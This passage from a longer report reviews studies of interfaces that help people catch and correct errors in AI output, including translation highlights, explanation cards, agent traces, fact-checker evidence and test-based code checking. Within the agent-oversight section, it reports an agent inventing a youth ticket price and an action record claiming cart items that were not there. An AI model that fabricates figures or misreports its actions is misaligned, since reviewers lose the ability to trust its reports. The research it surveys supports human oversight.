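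The researchers' suspicion about terminology checks would explain why highlights slowed people down on biomedical texts but sped them up on social media posts. The biomedical texts had more errors of accuracy, while the social media posts had more errors of style, which a native speaker can often fix on sight. The researchers did not time the look-ups, so this remains a hypothesis. The editing program had no glossaries, translation memories (stores of earlier translations) or spell-checkers, so that skill with such tools wouldn't affect the results. This made the comparison between highlights fair, but the experiment therefore tested them without the tools that would have made them easiest to act on.

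### What it costs to act on a flag

A simple formula shows why this matters:

time per corrected error = inspection time ÷ share of flags that are right + fixing time

If half the flags are right, the reviewer has to inspect two, on average, to find one real error. Suppose a translator needs 90 seconds to look up each flagged medical term and 5 seconds to type the correct term. Each corrected error then takes 90 ÷ 0.5 + 5 = 185 seconds. If every flag comes with the matching glossary entry and inspection takes 15 seconds, the time per corrected error falls to 15 ÷ 0.5 + 5 = 35 seconds.

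| | Half the flags are right | All the flags are right |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight only, 90-second look-up | 185 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Glossary entry attached, 15-second look-up | 35 seconds | 20 seconds |

In this example, attaching the glossary helps far more than perfecting the flags. Without the glossary, each error would take 95 seconds to handle even with a perfect highlighter. With it, an error would take that long only once five flags in six were false (15 × 6 + 5 = 95). Inspecting a flag for a style error might take 5 seconds, so even if half the flags were false, each error would take only 15 seconds.

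The formula assumes that dismissing a false flag takes as long as diagnosing a real error, and that the reviewer corrects every flagged error. A reviewer who corrects only 80% of them still spends time inspecting the rest, which raises the 185 seconds to 230. The formula also leaves out unflagged errors.

### Programmers and oncologists

Flags should therefore work better where people can check them quickly, and two studies of other kinds of output fit that expectation. In the earlier one, from the first years of AI code completion, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer worked on one program without highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted and one that highlighted the tokens other programmers had tended to edit. They had ten minutes per program and could run tests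 at any time.

| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Improbable tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Tokens likely to need editing | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on tokens likely to need editing than with highlights on improbable tokens. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, since 44% of programmers ran out of time with highlights on likely edits, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions.

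One of the programs converted numbers to base 7 and wrongly added a zero to each result. The edit-based method highlighted only that zero, while the probability-based method highlighted correct, ordinary keywords such as "class", "if" and "return". Programmers still kept 74% of the improbable tokens when these were highlighted, compared with 77% when they weren't. Highlights made a larger difference for the tokens that others had edited, lowering the share programmers kept from 54% to 35%.

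This was a best case, because the edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same programs. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has yet corrected. Even these highlights got only a neutral rating for usefulness. One programmer could not tell whether to delete the highlighted part, add something to it, or treat the whole line as wrong. Programmers could use the tests to check a repair, but they still had to work out what was wrong with the highlighted code.

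Planning radiotherapy for prostate cancer requires exact outlines of the prostate and rectum. In a study by Rogowski and colleagues, four experienced oncologists corrected AI-drawn outlines for 35 patients due for this treatment. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again, with a coloured map of the model's uncertainty laid over the scan. They could inspect a doubtful spot without looking anything up, because the relevant part of the scan was directly under the colour.

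Three of the oncologists were faster with the map, by 14%, 15% and 33%. The fourth estimated seven minutes per patient both times. The largest change was in the areas of lowest uncertainty around the prostate, where the oncologists edited 50% fewer points than before. The researchers had expected the map to direct attention to the uncertain areas. The oncologists seem to have saved time largely by leaving alone what the map showed as safe.

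That is good only if the skipped edits were unnecessary. The AI's outlines were already very close to the oncologists' own, so many of the earlier edits may have reflected personal preference. But the researchers did not compare the results with an independently verified outline, so the oncologists may also have trusted the model too much. The oncologists had also seen every patient before they got the map, so some of the speed may have come from practice.

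### Flags with a reason and a next step

If bare flags leave too much work to the reviewer, they could come with guidance. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for long AI answers. The system marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as pairs of statements that seem to conflict, and ranks them in a list. Clicking on one opens a card that explains what may be wrong and why, and suggests a response. The reviewer might search for a source, ask the model to clarify, compare another model's answer, put off judgment or discard the item.

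In a test of U-Lens, 18 people prepared AI-written background material for a teammate. Each used U-Lens for one text and a simpler display for another. The simpler display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants could check only five items per text.

| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without an error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
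| Average time per check | 211 seconds | 159 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 62.5% | 72.5% |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration on the NASA-TLX scales. The first part of the cost formula gives a rough estimate of the gain. With the labels, about 65% of checks went to real errors, so each real error took 211 ÷ 0.65, or about 325 seconds of checking. With U-Lens, about 97% of checks went to real errors, and each took about 163 seconds, or half as long.

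The reasons on the cards may have helped more than the recommended actions. Participants took the main recommended action in only 43 of their 90 checks, but 10 of the 18 said the system helped them work out what to ask a model or look for on a page. One mentioned a card suggesting a location might have been confused, which is a more specific thing to check than "low support". Eight found the cards too long or repetitive, and one of them mostly wanted to know why the system doubted the passage. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the ranking or the smaller marks, since U-Lens had all of these and the comparison display had none. Mei and colleagues also chose texts with a moderate number of errors. In ordinary work with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false.

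A flag can help without a written explanation. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) describes software that highlights a doubtful phrase in a translation together with its counterpart in the original. The software deletes a pair of corresponding phrases, one from each text, and scores how similar in meaning the remaining texts are. If the deletion makes them much more alike, that pair probably contains the difference. Forty bilingual crowd workers looked for serious errors in English translations from Portuguese, some with the highlights and some without. The workers caught a significantly larger share of errors that reversed a meaning, such as "harms" in place of "benefits", when they had the highlights. The highlights did not significantly help with the other errors, such as invented phrases, which were easier to spot without help.

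Paired highlights show the reviewer where to look in the original, but they don't supply the right wording. For a term like *volume dell'ictus*, the translator would still need a glossary or a suggested replacement.

### Errors without a flag

People who used flags in several of these studies worried that unflagged text would get too little scrutiny. An oncologist feared that inexperienced colleagues would hesitate to edit outside the coloured region. A participant in the U-Lens study said they definitely wouldn't verify a sentence the system hadn't marked, and six of the 18 felt that following the marks broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. A crowd worker checking translations thought that relying on highlights might make people less aware of errors elsewhere. Several programmers in the code-completion study took the lack of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct.

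Suppose a reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 errors in a text without flags. When flags mark 60 of those 100 errors, the reviewer corrects 48 of the marked ones. If the reviewer still reads the unmarked text as carefully as before and corrects half of the other 40 errors, the total rises to 68. If the reviewer stops reading unmarked text, the total is 48, slightly worse than without flags. Reading only the marked text would also be much faster, and the reviewer might well prefer it.

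Some of the professional translators instead disregarded the highlights and checked every sentence after noticing errors that the highlights had missed. This protects the quality of the text but gives up most of the time that highlights could save. A designer who adds highlights therefore needs to know how many errors reviewers correct both inside and outside the highlighted text.

No threshold helps with missing content, because there is nothing to highlight. The base-7 program also failed to handle one special case that the supplied tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights left the case unhandled, as did three of the ten with the other highlights and two of the eleven with none. The numbers are too small to show that highlights made the omission more likely, but the three with edit-based highlights submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, sooner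 than the others who left the case unhandled. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin where something may be missing, but they have not tested this.

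## What explanations and action records cost the reviewer

An explanation has to be useful enough to justify the time and attention it takes. U-Lens saved reviewers time, but some of them still found the cards too long. Passive explanations are more likely to waste reviewers' time and attention because reviewers can only read them.

Suppose the translator's editor shows a paragraph beside every highlighted phrase, describing how the system chose its wording. For *volume dell'ictus*, the translator now has more to read and a second thing to verify, since the paragraph may be wrong. It might credit a medical dictionary that the system never used. Switching between the paragraph, the English and the Italian also takes attention away from the term itself. If the paragraph sounds sensible, the translator may accept a term that would otherwise have looked odd.

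Reading time is the easiest of these burdens to estimate. If an explanation takes 20 seconds to read and saves 90 seconds of diagnosis when the output is wrong, showing it with every output saves time only if more than 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%, of outputs are wrong. If 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, the reviewer would spend 2,000 seconds reading explanations and save at most 900 seconds of diagnosis.

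### Early experiments on load

Researchers were studying how explanations can hinder reviewers before long AI-written explanations became common. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes experiments in which several thousand people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. People who could see how the model worked were less likely than those who saw only its predictions to correct the large mistakes it made on unusual apartments.

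The researchers suspected that people were overloaded with information from the model and so failed to notice how odd the apartment was. The last experiment tested this by drawing some participants' attention to the oddity. Among the others, the visible model again led to fewer corrections. In the first two experiments, people did worst on several measures when the model was both visible and complex, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Across these experiments, the visible model seems to have burdened people mainly by taking up their attention rather than by adding reading time.

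In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023), 271 prospective physicians worked with different types of explanation in a COVID-19 scenario. The type of explanation strongly affected their mental load, their performance and the time they took. Explanations of a single prediction ranked best for mental efficiency.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that people felt less cognitive load and relied on the AI more when it showed high confidence. A reviewer who finds the work easy for that reason may miss errors the AI makes with high confidence.

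### Explanations that made the work easier

Explanations can also reduce the reviewer's workload, as in one study where the task was to correct AI output. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to soft-boil eggs in a simulated cooking machine with six settings. The recommended values came from Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings and uses the results to predict which to try next. Some of the values were off, and participants had five attempts per egg to correct them. They saw only the recommended values for three eggs, and for three more they also saw which settings to leave alone and a range for each of the others.

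| | Values only | Values and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 29% | 54% |
| Mental demand, 0–100 | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort, 0–100 | 64.3 | 57.7 |

The explanation's format (bar chart, set of rules or sentence) did not significantly affect these results. The overall NASA-TLX score also did not change significantly, but it may understate the benefit. Participants' ratings of their own performance rose by 17 points, and if the total counted higher ratings as more load, that rise would cancel most of the improvement elsewhere.

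All participants cooked the three eggs without explanations first, so practice could account for part of the gain, though probably not all of it, since each egg needed different values. The explanations were also correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an explanation points to the wrong setting.

These explanations specified which values to change and roughly what to change them to. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested more directly whether an explanation's content matters. Its 189 participants chose the age at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security. After each of ten practice cases, all participants saw the best answer. One group got nothing more, another also got an empty explanation, and a third got an informative one. If the best age was 70, the empty explanation was that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits.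 The informative one was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments.

All three groups then worked through ten test cases without explanations. Answers were off by an average of 2.9 years in the group that had earlier seen no explanations, 3.1 years in the group that had seen empty ones and 2.5 years in the group that had seen informative ones. The informative group was significantly more accurate than the empty group, but not significantly more accurate than the group without explanations. It did earn significantly higher bonuses than the group without explanations. Bonuses were paid only for answers within four years of the best answer.

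In one experiment, participants were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were empty or informative. A designer who only asks reviewers whether they like the explanations could therefore keep useless ones. The experiment tested how well people learned a task, not how well they reviewed outputs, but reviewers presumably gain just as little from empty explanations.

### What reviewers missed in an agent's record

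An agent's explanation, or action trace, can get very long because it covers everything the agent did. It typically contains a plan, a description of each step with a reason, summaries and screenshots. To correct the result, the reviewer first has to find the step that went wrong.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people manage this. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that can use a browser, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with AI agents.

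In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could see the ordinary trace and step in. They had the agent put a pizza in an online cart, collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets for four visits. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza runs, five of ten recipe runs and ten of twelve aquarium runs.

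The agent's most common fault in the aquarium task was making up an estimate when it couldn't find the youth price, which it did in six runs. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Two participants noticed the agent's hidden assumption that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

Nine of the 12 participants found the action record wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Participants also had to verify the record as well as the result. One added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, and the record listed all three items as in the cart. The participant believed the record, but the cart held only two items. A shorter record would have taken less time to read but could have contained the same error.

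### Three shorter versions of the record

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design gave a short justification of the answer, with individual phrases linked to screenshots. The specification design listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick against each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether each answer was right. They could open the full trace at any time.

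| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The differences are less reliable than they look. Each design had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The percentages for wrong answers imply 23 judgments per design, so the gap between 39% and 65% would be six judgments. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. The times include thinking aloud.

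Participants' comments about their mistakes are more informative. Six justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because a sensible sequence of steps looks the same whether the agent carried them out well or badly. The mere presence of supporting evidence reassured others. People may not know exactly why they accepted an answer, but these comments directly support the worry that a plausible account lowers suspicion.

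Removing the process also caused problems. Participants found it hard to connect the specification with what the agent had done. They opened the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays, but the eight participants who ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

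### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot, and each screenshot linked to the website. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

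The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Plain trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
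| Confidence when they missed one, 1–7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

These estimates are all rough because so few people took part. The 95% confidence interval for time saved on wrong answers runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for the effect on confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48, both on right answers. Participants accepted every right answer with the new interface but rejected right answers twice with the plain trace. They did not find more errors with the new interface, since the reported averages work out if they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each.

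The change in confidence may matter more than the time saved. With the plain trace, participants who accepted a wrong answer were less confident (3.6) than those who accepted a right one (5.0), so an organisation could, for example, have sent hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, confidence was about the same for wrong answers (4.8) and right ones (4.7).

The researchers suspect that the green ticks were partly to blame. They had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly described it as met. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to settle, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. But many of them did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy. Several wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday use.

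### Reasoning that fits on one screen

A better layout did help people find errors in a more self-contained task. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 students AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student judged ten solutions and named the faulty step in any that seemed wrong. One group read the reasoning as ordinary text (a chain of thought). The other groups got the same reasoning as text in separate steps, as lines of simple program code, or as a graph with arrows connecting the quantities. These three displays also showed the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the reasoning, and gave each quantity the same colour throughout.

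| Display | Correct judgments | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Reviewers were significantly more accurate with all three interactive displays than with plain text, but direct comparisons did not show that they were significantly faster with any of them. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for judgments, faulty steps and time, which is presumably a copying mistake, but the separate comparisons support the accuracy gains.

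Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average for any display. Higher scores in the first column could therefore reflect either better judgment or greater suspicion. The second column is more convincing because students had to find the mistake. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence of how often an interactive display would make people reject good work.

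The result fits the worry about split attention. The students had to compare each step with the problem, and the new displays put the two side by side and used colour to connect them. The displays differed from the old ones in several ways, so it isn't clear which changes helped. The task was also easier to check than an agent's work, because everything the students needed was on the screen. In the aquarium example, the agent failed to find the youth price, so rearranging its trace could not have supplied it.

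### Reading too much into an explanation

A reviewer who wants to correct an output may also draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One of the explanations listed how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Four people took this as a guide to what the applicant should change. One reasoned that because three factors had lowered the score, their values must be too low and the applicant should raise them. The list doesn't support that conclusion because it shows the effect of the current values, not what would happen with different ones.

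Showing more explanations didn't reliably solve the problem. The interviewees next saw three explanations that together contained the answers to all the researchers' questions. They often stayed with the one they found most intuitive and treated the others as confirmation, or ignored any that seemed to contradict it.

The researchers then tested the effect of stating the explanations' limits directly, in an online experiment with 316 people. Each person studied either the list of factors or curves that showed how the score would change if one factor changed. One group had only the explanation and a short note. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question went beyond the explanation and why. The third group's chatbot did the same, then supplied a different explanation that contained the answer. Everyone later took a ten-question test without the chatbot. For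 six of the questions, the correct response was that the question couldn't be answered from the explanation.

| Help before the test | Limits recognised, list of factors | Limits recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a short note | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also supplied the missing information | 66% | 61% |

Participants who had the full chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't just learned to reply "cannot tell" to everything. The study took about 16 minutes with either chatbot and 10 minutes without one, partly because people had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Even the best-supported group overlooked the limits in more than a third of cases.

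### Deciding what to show

Designers can cut much of an agent's record. Text that only restates the output doesn't help the reviewer, as the empty pension explanations showed, and routine steps don't each need a paragraph. Most participants in the last Microsoft study also ignored a short written summary of the agent's path. A line is worth keeping if it could change the reviewer's decision or help them find what needs changing.

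The interface can hide the details of each step until the reviewer asks for them. In the earlier example, an explanation took 20 seconds to read and saved 90 seconds when the output was wrong. If the reviewer opens it only for the 25 most doubtful outputs in 100, and eight of those are wrong, the reading takes 500 seconds and saves 720. The details have to appear quickly, though. Delays longer than about one second interrupt people's thinking, according to earlier research on computer interfaces cited in *X-SYS*, a design for interactive explanation systems (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026).

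Showing details on request doesn't help with errors that the reviewer never suspects. For those, the interface needs a short list that is always visible, and the agent's unmet requirements and assumptions are good candidates. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised the assumptions in particular, and two used them to find errors. One suggested putting the unverified requirements and the most important assumptions where people would see them first. For the aquarium task, such a list might look like this:

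| Item | Status | Detail for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Day ticket for the five-year-old | Not found | The agent used an estimate. Link to the price page. |
| Place of residence | Assumed | Outside Washington State. Residents pay a different price. |
| Dates of the visits | Assumed | The same price for all four visits. Prices vary by day. |
| Number of visits | Met | The calculation uses four visits. |

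Each line of the list names something the reviewer could look up or replace. The list could also show how much each item affects the total, so the reviewer can decide whether an estimate is worth checking. For example, with four visits, a one-dollar error in the child's ticket price changes the total for day tickets by four dollars.

The status should separate "not found", which means the reviewer has to look for a price, from "contradicted", which means the answer breaks a condition. A tick should probably appear only when something other than the agent's own account has confirmed the requirement. Otherwise, "reported by the agent" would be more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test this distinction, and it might not reduce the misplaced confidence they found. They also wrote their lists by hand, whereas a working product would have to generate them and would make mistakes.

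A list of assumptions can include only the choices that a person or program has recognised as choices. Two participants in the last study became suspicious when the list was short or empty, and every participant thought on at least one task that the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough. Some wanted a search engine so they could look for missing information themselves, because the agent's action record covered only the pages it had opened.

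## Giving the reviewer ways to check a doubtful passage

A highlight on *volume dell'ictus* gives the translator a reason to doubt the phrase, but the translator also needs a check whose result depends on whether the phrase is right. A general dictionary doesn't help, because *ictus* is a real Italian medical word and has an entry either way. An Italian cardiology article that uses the term for the amount of blood pumped with each beat would settle the doubt and supply the correct term.

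Checks on other outputs must also be able to reveal a defect. Many of the programmers who supervised a coding agent ran checks that would have given the same result with or without the defect. An interface can help by putting a source passage beside the claim, running a search in advance, providing a test the reviewer can run, or letting the reviewer change an input and recalculate.

### What people check on their own

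In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. One open question was whether people check AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least some of the time, and 13% said they always do.

A quarter said they compare the output with other sources, usually through a search engine or a website. A few asked a second AI tool or a human expert. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for a reason to doubt a result may skip the check when an error is hard to spot.

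Many of those who don't check said they trust the tool or use it only for unimportant things. Others objected to the effort, and one wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." These are self-reports, and people may well check less than they say.

The survey also asked people to mark the words they liked and disliked in sample notices. They liked reminders to double-check the results and disliked statements that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. Some wanted to know exactly how to check, and one asked for ways to do it "quickly and easily".

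### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Since people mostly check by searching the web, software could run the search for them. The designer then has to decide how much of the software's work to show. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how much to show at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Skilled raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

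The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and used the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

The fact-checker matched the labels on 87.7% of the sentences, while paid online raters without help matched 75.1% on average. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. It makes sense to send those sentences to people, so the researchers examined which kind of help worked best on them.

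They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and the last saw a "debate", two write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts. Only showing search results together with the selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. This table shows why some of the other kinds of help did not.

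| What raters saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse |
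| All of these and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Two opposing write-ups | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the fact-checker's full reasoning and verdicts did best when it was right, but they also accepted its mistakes. Raters who saw only quotations had to reach their own conclusion, and a good quotation could help them even when the fact-checker had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Showing only the search results made no difference, and Jain and colleagues suspect raters may have ignored them. Finding the relevant lines seems to be much of the work, so a link that opens at the right sentence probably helps more than a link to a whole article.

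The evidence can still mislead reviewers. The software guaranteed that each quotation came from the page, but the page could be unreliable or irrelevant, and the interface warned raters about this. The study doesn't show how raters handle bad evidence, because the researchers sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the quotations were sound. The risk is probably greater when the same model writes a claim and chooses the evidence for it, since one misunderstanding can affect both. A reviewer who sees only supporting passages can't tell whether other sources disagree. Letting the reviewer see and change the search terms would at least make it easier to look further.

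The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped raters significantly on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate than having no help. A team that tests an interface on beginners should therefore retest it once they have gained experience.

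### Checking while writing, and again afterwards

The raters in that study judged sentences but did not have to change them. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, built checking into InkSync, a text editor in which an AI model suggests edits that the writer can accept or dismiss with a click. If an edit adds new information, InkSync shows a warning. The model only has to detect that the information wasn't in the document before, which is much easier than judging whether it is false. The model's labels agreed with human labels on 97.5% of 200 sampled edits.

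A button beside the warning generates a few search queries for verifying the edit, and clicking one opens the results in a browser. Later, an audit view highlights all the AI-written text that remains in the document so that the writer or a second person can check it.

In a test, 35 participants adapted emails from a fictional travel agency to customers going to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4, to add subtle factual errors to about half of its replies. Participants edited one email without the warnings and verification button and another with them. They then audited an email that somebody had already edited.

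| Support | Inaccurate edits kept out or marked as incorrect |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Warnings and verification while editing | 43.5% |
| Warnings and verification, then an audit | 73% |

If the audited emails were typical, participants caught about half of the inaccurate edits left after the first stage (29.5 of the remaining 56.5 percentage points) during the audit. People may catch more in an audit because checking is their only task. While editing, participants started about two verifications per email, although the model suggested about six edits, half of them inaccurate. In the audit, they were told to check all the AI-written text.

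Everyone edited without the verification tools first. By the time they got the tools, they may have noticed that the model made things up, and some of the improvement could have come from that suspicion. Errors were also far more common than in ordinary use. The 73% includes errors that auditors only marked, so it isn't a correction rate. The audit view didn't allow editing, so somebody still had to return to the editor to correct them.

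Each verification took 44 seconds on average. Participants found the suggested searches helpful (4.3 out of 5) but were less sure that they were sufficient (3.8).

### Tests that the reviewer confirms or rejects

Programmers can check code by running it, but they first need to think of a test that would reveal a mistake. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that proposes the tests itself. It has a language model write several versions of a program along with some tests, then runs every test on every version. The programmer sees one test at a time and says whether the program should pass it. TiCoder then discards the versions that conflict with the answer.

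To choose the first question, the system counts how many versions pass each test and how many fail it, and divides the smaller number by the larger. With five versions, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. A test that one passes and four fail scores 0.25, and one that all five pass scores 0. The system asks about the test with the highest score, because either answer will eliminate a good share of the versions.

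In the room-booking task, where the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes, such a system might have asked whether a class ending at ten and another starting at ten should become one booking. Most people could answer that without reading code. But if every version had merged the two classes, the test would have scored 0 and the system would probably never have asked the question.

In a controlled study, 15 programmers each worked on three tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, they had to find the one correct program among five AI suggestions. One assistant only listed the programs. Another first asked them to confirm or reject two tests, and the third asked them to type the output that each test should produce.

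| Assistant | Correct choices | Cognitive load, 0–100 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of programs | 40% | 45.5 | 328 seconds |
| Confirm or reject tests | 84% | 28.0 | 284 seconds |
| Type the expected output | 64% | 29.5 | 254 seconds |

Participants were significantly more accurate than with the plain list only when they confirmed or rejected tests. Both test-based assistants significantly reduced cognitive load, measured with five NASA-TLX questions. The differences in time were not significant.

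One task shows why confirming an answer was easier than typing it. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 confirmed it, but half of those who had to type an answer typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. Because a wrong response makes TiCoder discard every correct program, they recommend letting people skip a question.

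The researchers chose tests that would each eliminate one or two faulty programs, which a real system can't guarantee. Even after participants answered both tests correctly, two or three faulty programs remained alongside the correct one, so participants still had to examine the code.

*Intent Formalization* (2026), a research agenda for making AI-written code reliable, notes that approved tests can stay with the program as regression tests, which programmers rerun after later changes to see whether an old error has come back.

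### Seeing what the program does

A test usually shows only a program's final result. Live programming also shows the values computed at each line and updates them whenever the programmer edits the code. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people, most of them students, two tasks, each with five AI suggestions. Eight had the live display, and the other nine could run the code and add commands to print values.

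One task was to find the most frequent pair of letters in a string and, in a tie, return the pair that comes first alphabetically. None of the five suggestions handled ties correctly. Three people without the live display accepted a faulty suggestion. One of them relied on a code comment describing alphabetical order, which the code did not implement. Five of the eight people with the display discovered the problem by looking at the intermediate values, which showed two pairs with the same count.

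In the other task, calculating statistics from a table of data about dogs, three people without the live display ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions were right. Across both tasks, there were six failures to judge the code without the display and none with it, but with so few participants the difference was not significant for either task.

The effect on cognitive load depended on the task. For the dog data, people with the live display reported significantly less mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt more successful. For the letter pairs, the display did not significantly reduce load on any scale. Ferdowsi and colleagues think this is because most of the work there was repairing the code, and some people with the display found the fault but ran out of time trying to fix it. The researchers conclude that live values help people repair code when they already have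 possible fixes in mind and want to try them quickly, but people with no idea what to change need other help.

### Changing an input and recalculating

Five people working on the dog data with the live display added small calculations, such as the average of a few cells, and compared them with the program's output. Reviewers who don't write code could make similar checks if the interface let them change a number and see the new result.

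The agent that made up a youth ticket price was comparing annual aquarium passes with day tickets. Suppose the passes cost the family $300 and the agent puts the day tickets at $90 per visit. Over four visits, the passes would save 4 × 90 − 300 = $60. A reviewer who can edit the youth price will find that the saving disappears once the ticket is $15 cheaper than the agent assumed. If the price can't plausibly be that far off, the reviewer can advise the family to buy the passes without finding the real price. The $60 figure would still need correcting before anyone relied on it.

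Recalculating gives correct totals only if the formula is right. If the formula leaves out a discount for local residents, every total will be wrong for a family living nearby, whatever youth price the reviewer enters. The reviewer therefore needs to see the formula as well as the numbers, and to have some independent idea of what the formula should include.

### When checking costs more than the work

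One person in the survey wrote that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI", and sometimes that is true. Suppose a medical abstract contains 25 doubtful terms and each takes 90 seconds to look up, for a total of 37.5 minutes. If translating the abstract from scratch would take 40 minutes, the machine translation saves the translator only 2.5 minutes, before counting the time needed for corrections.

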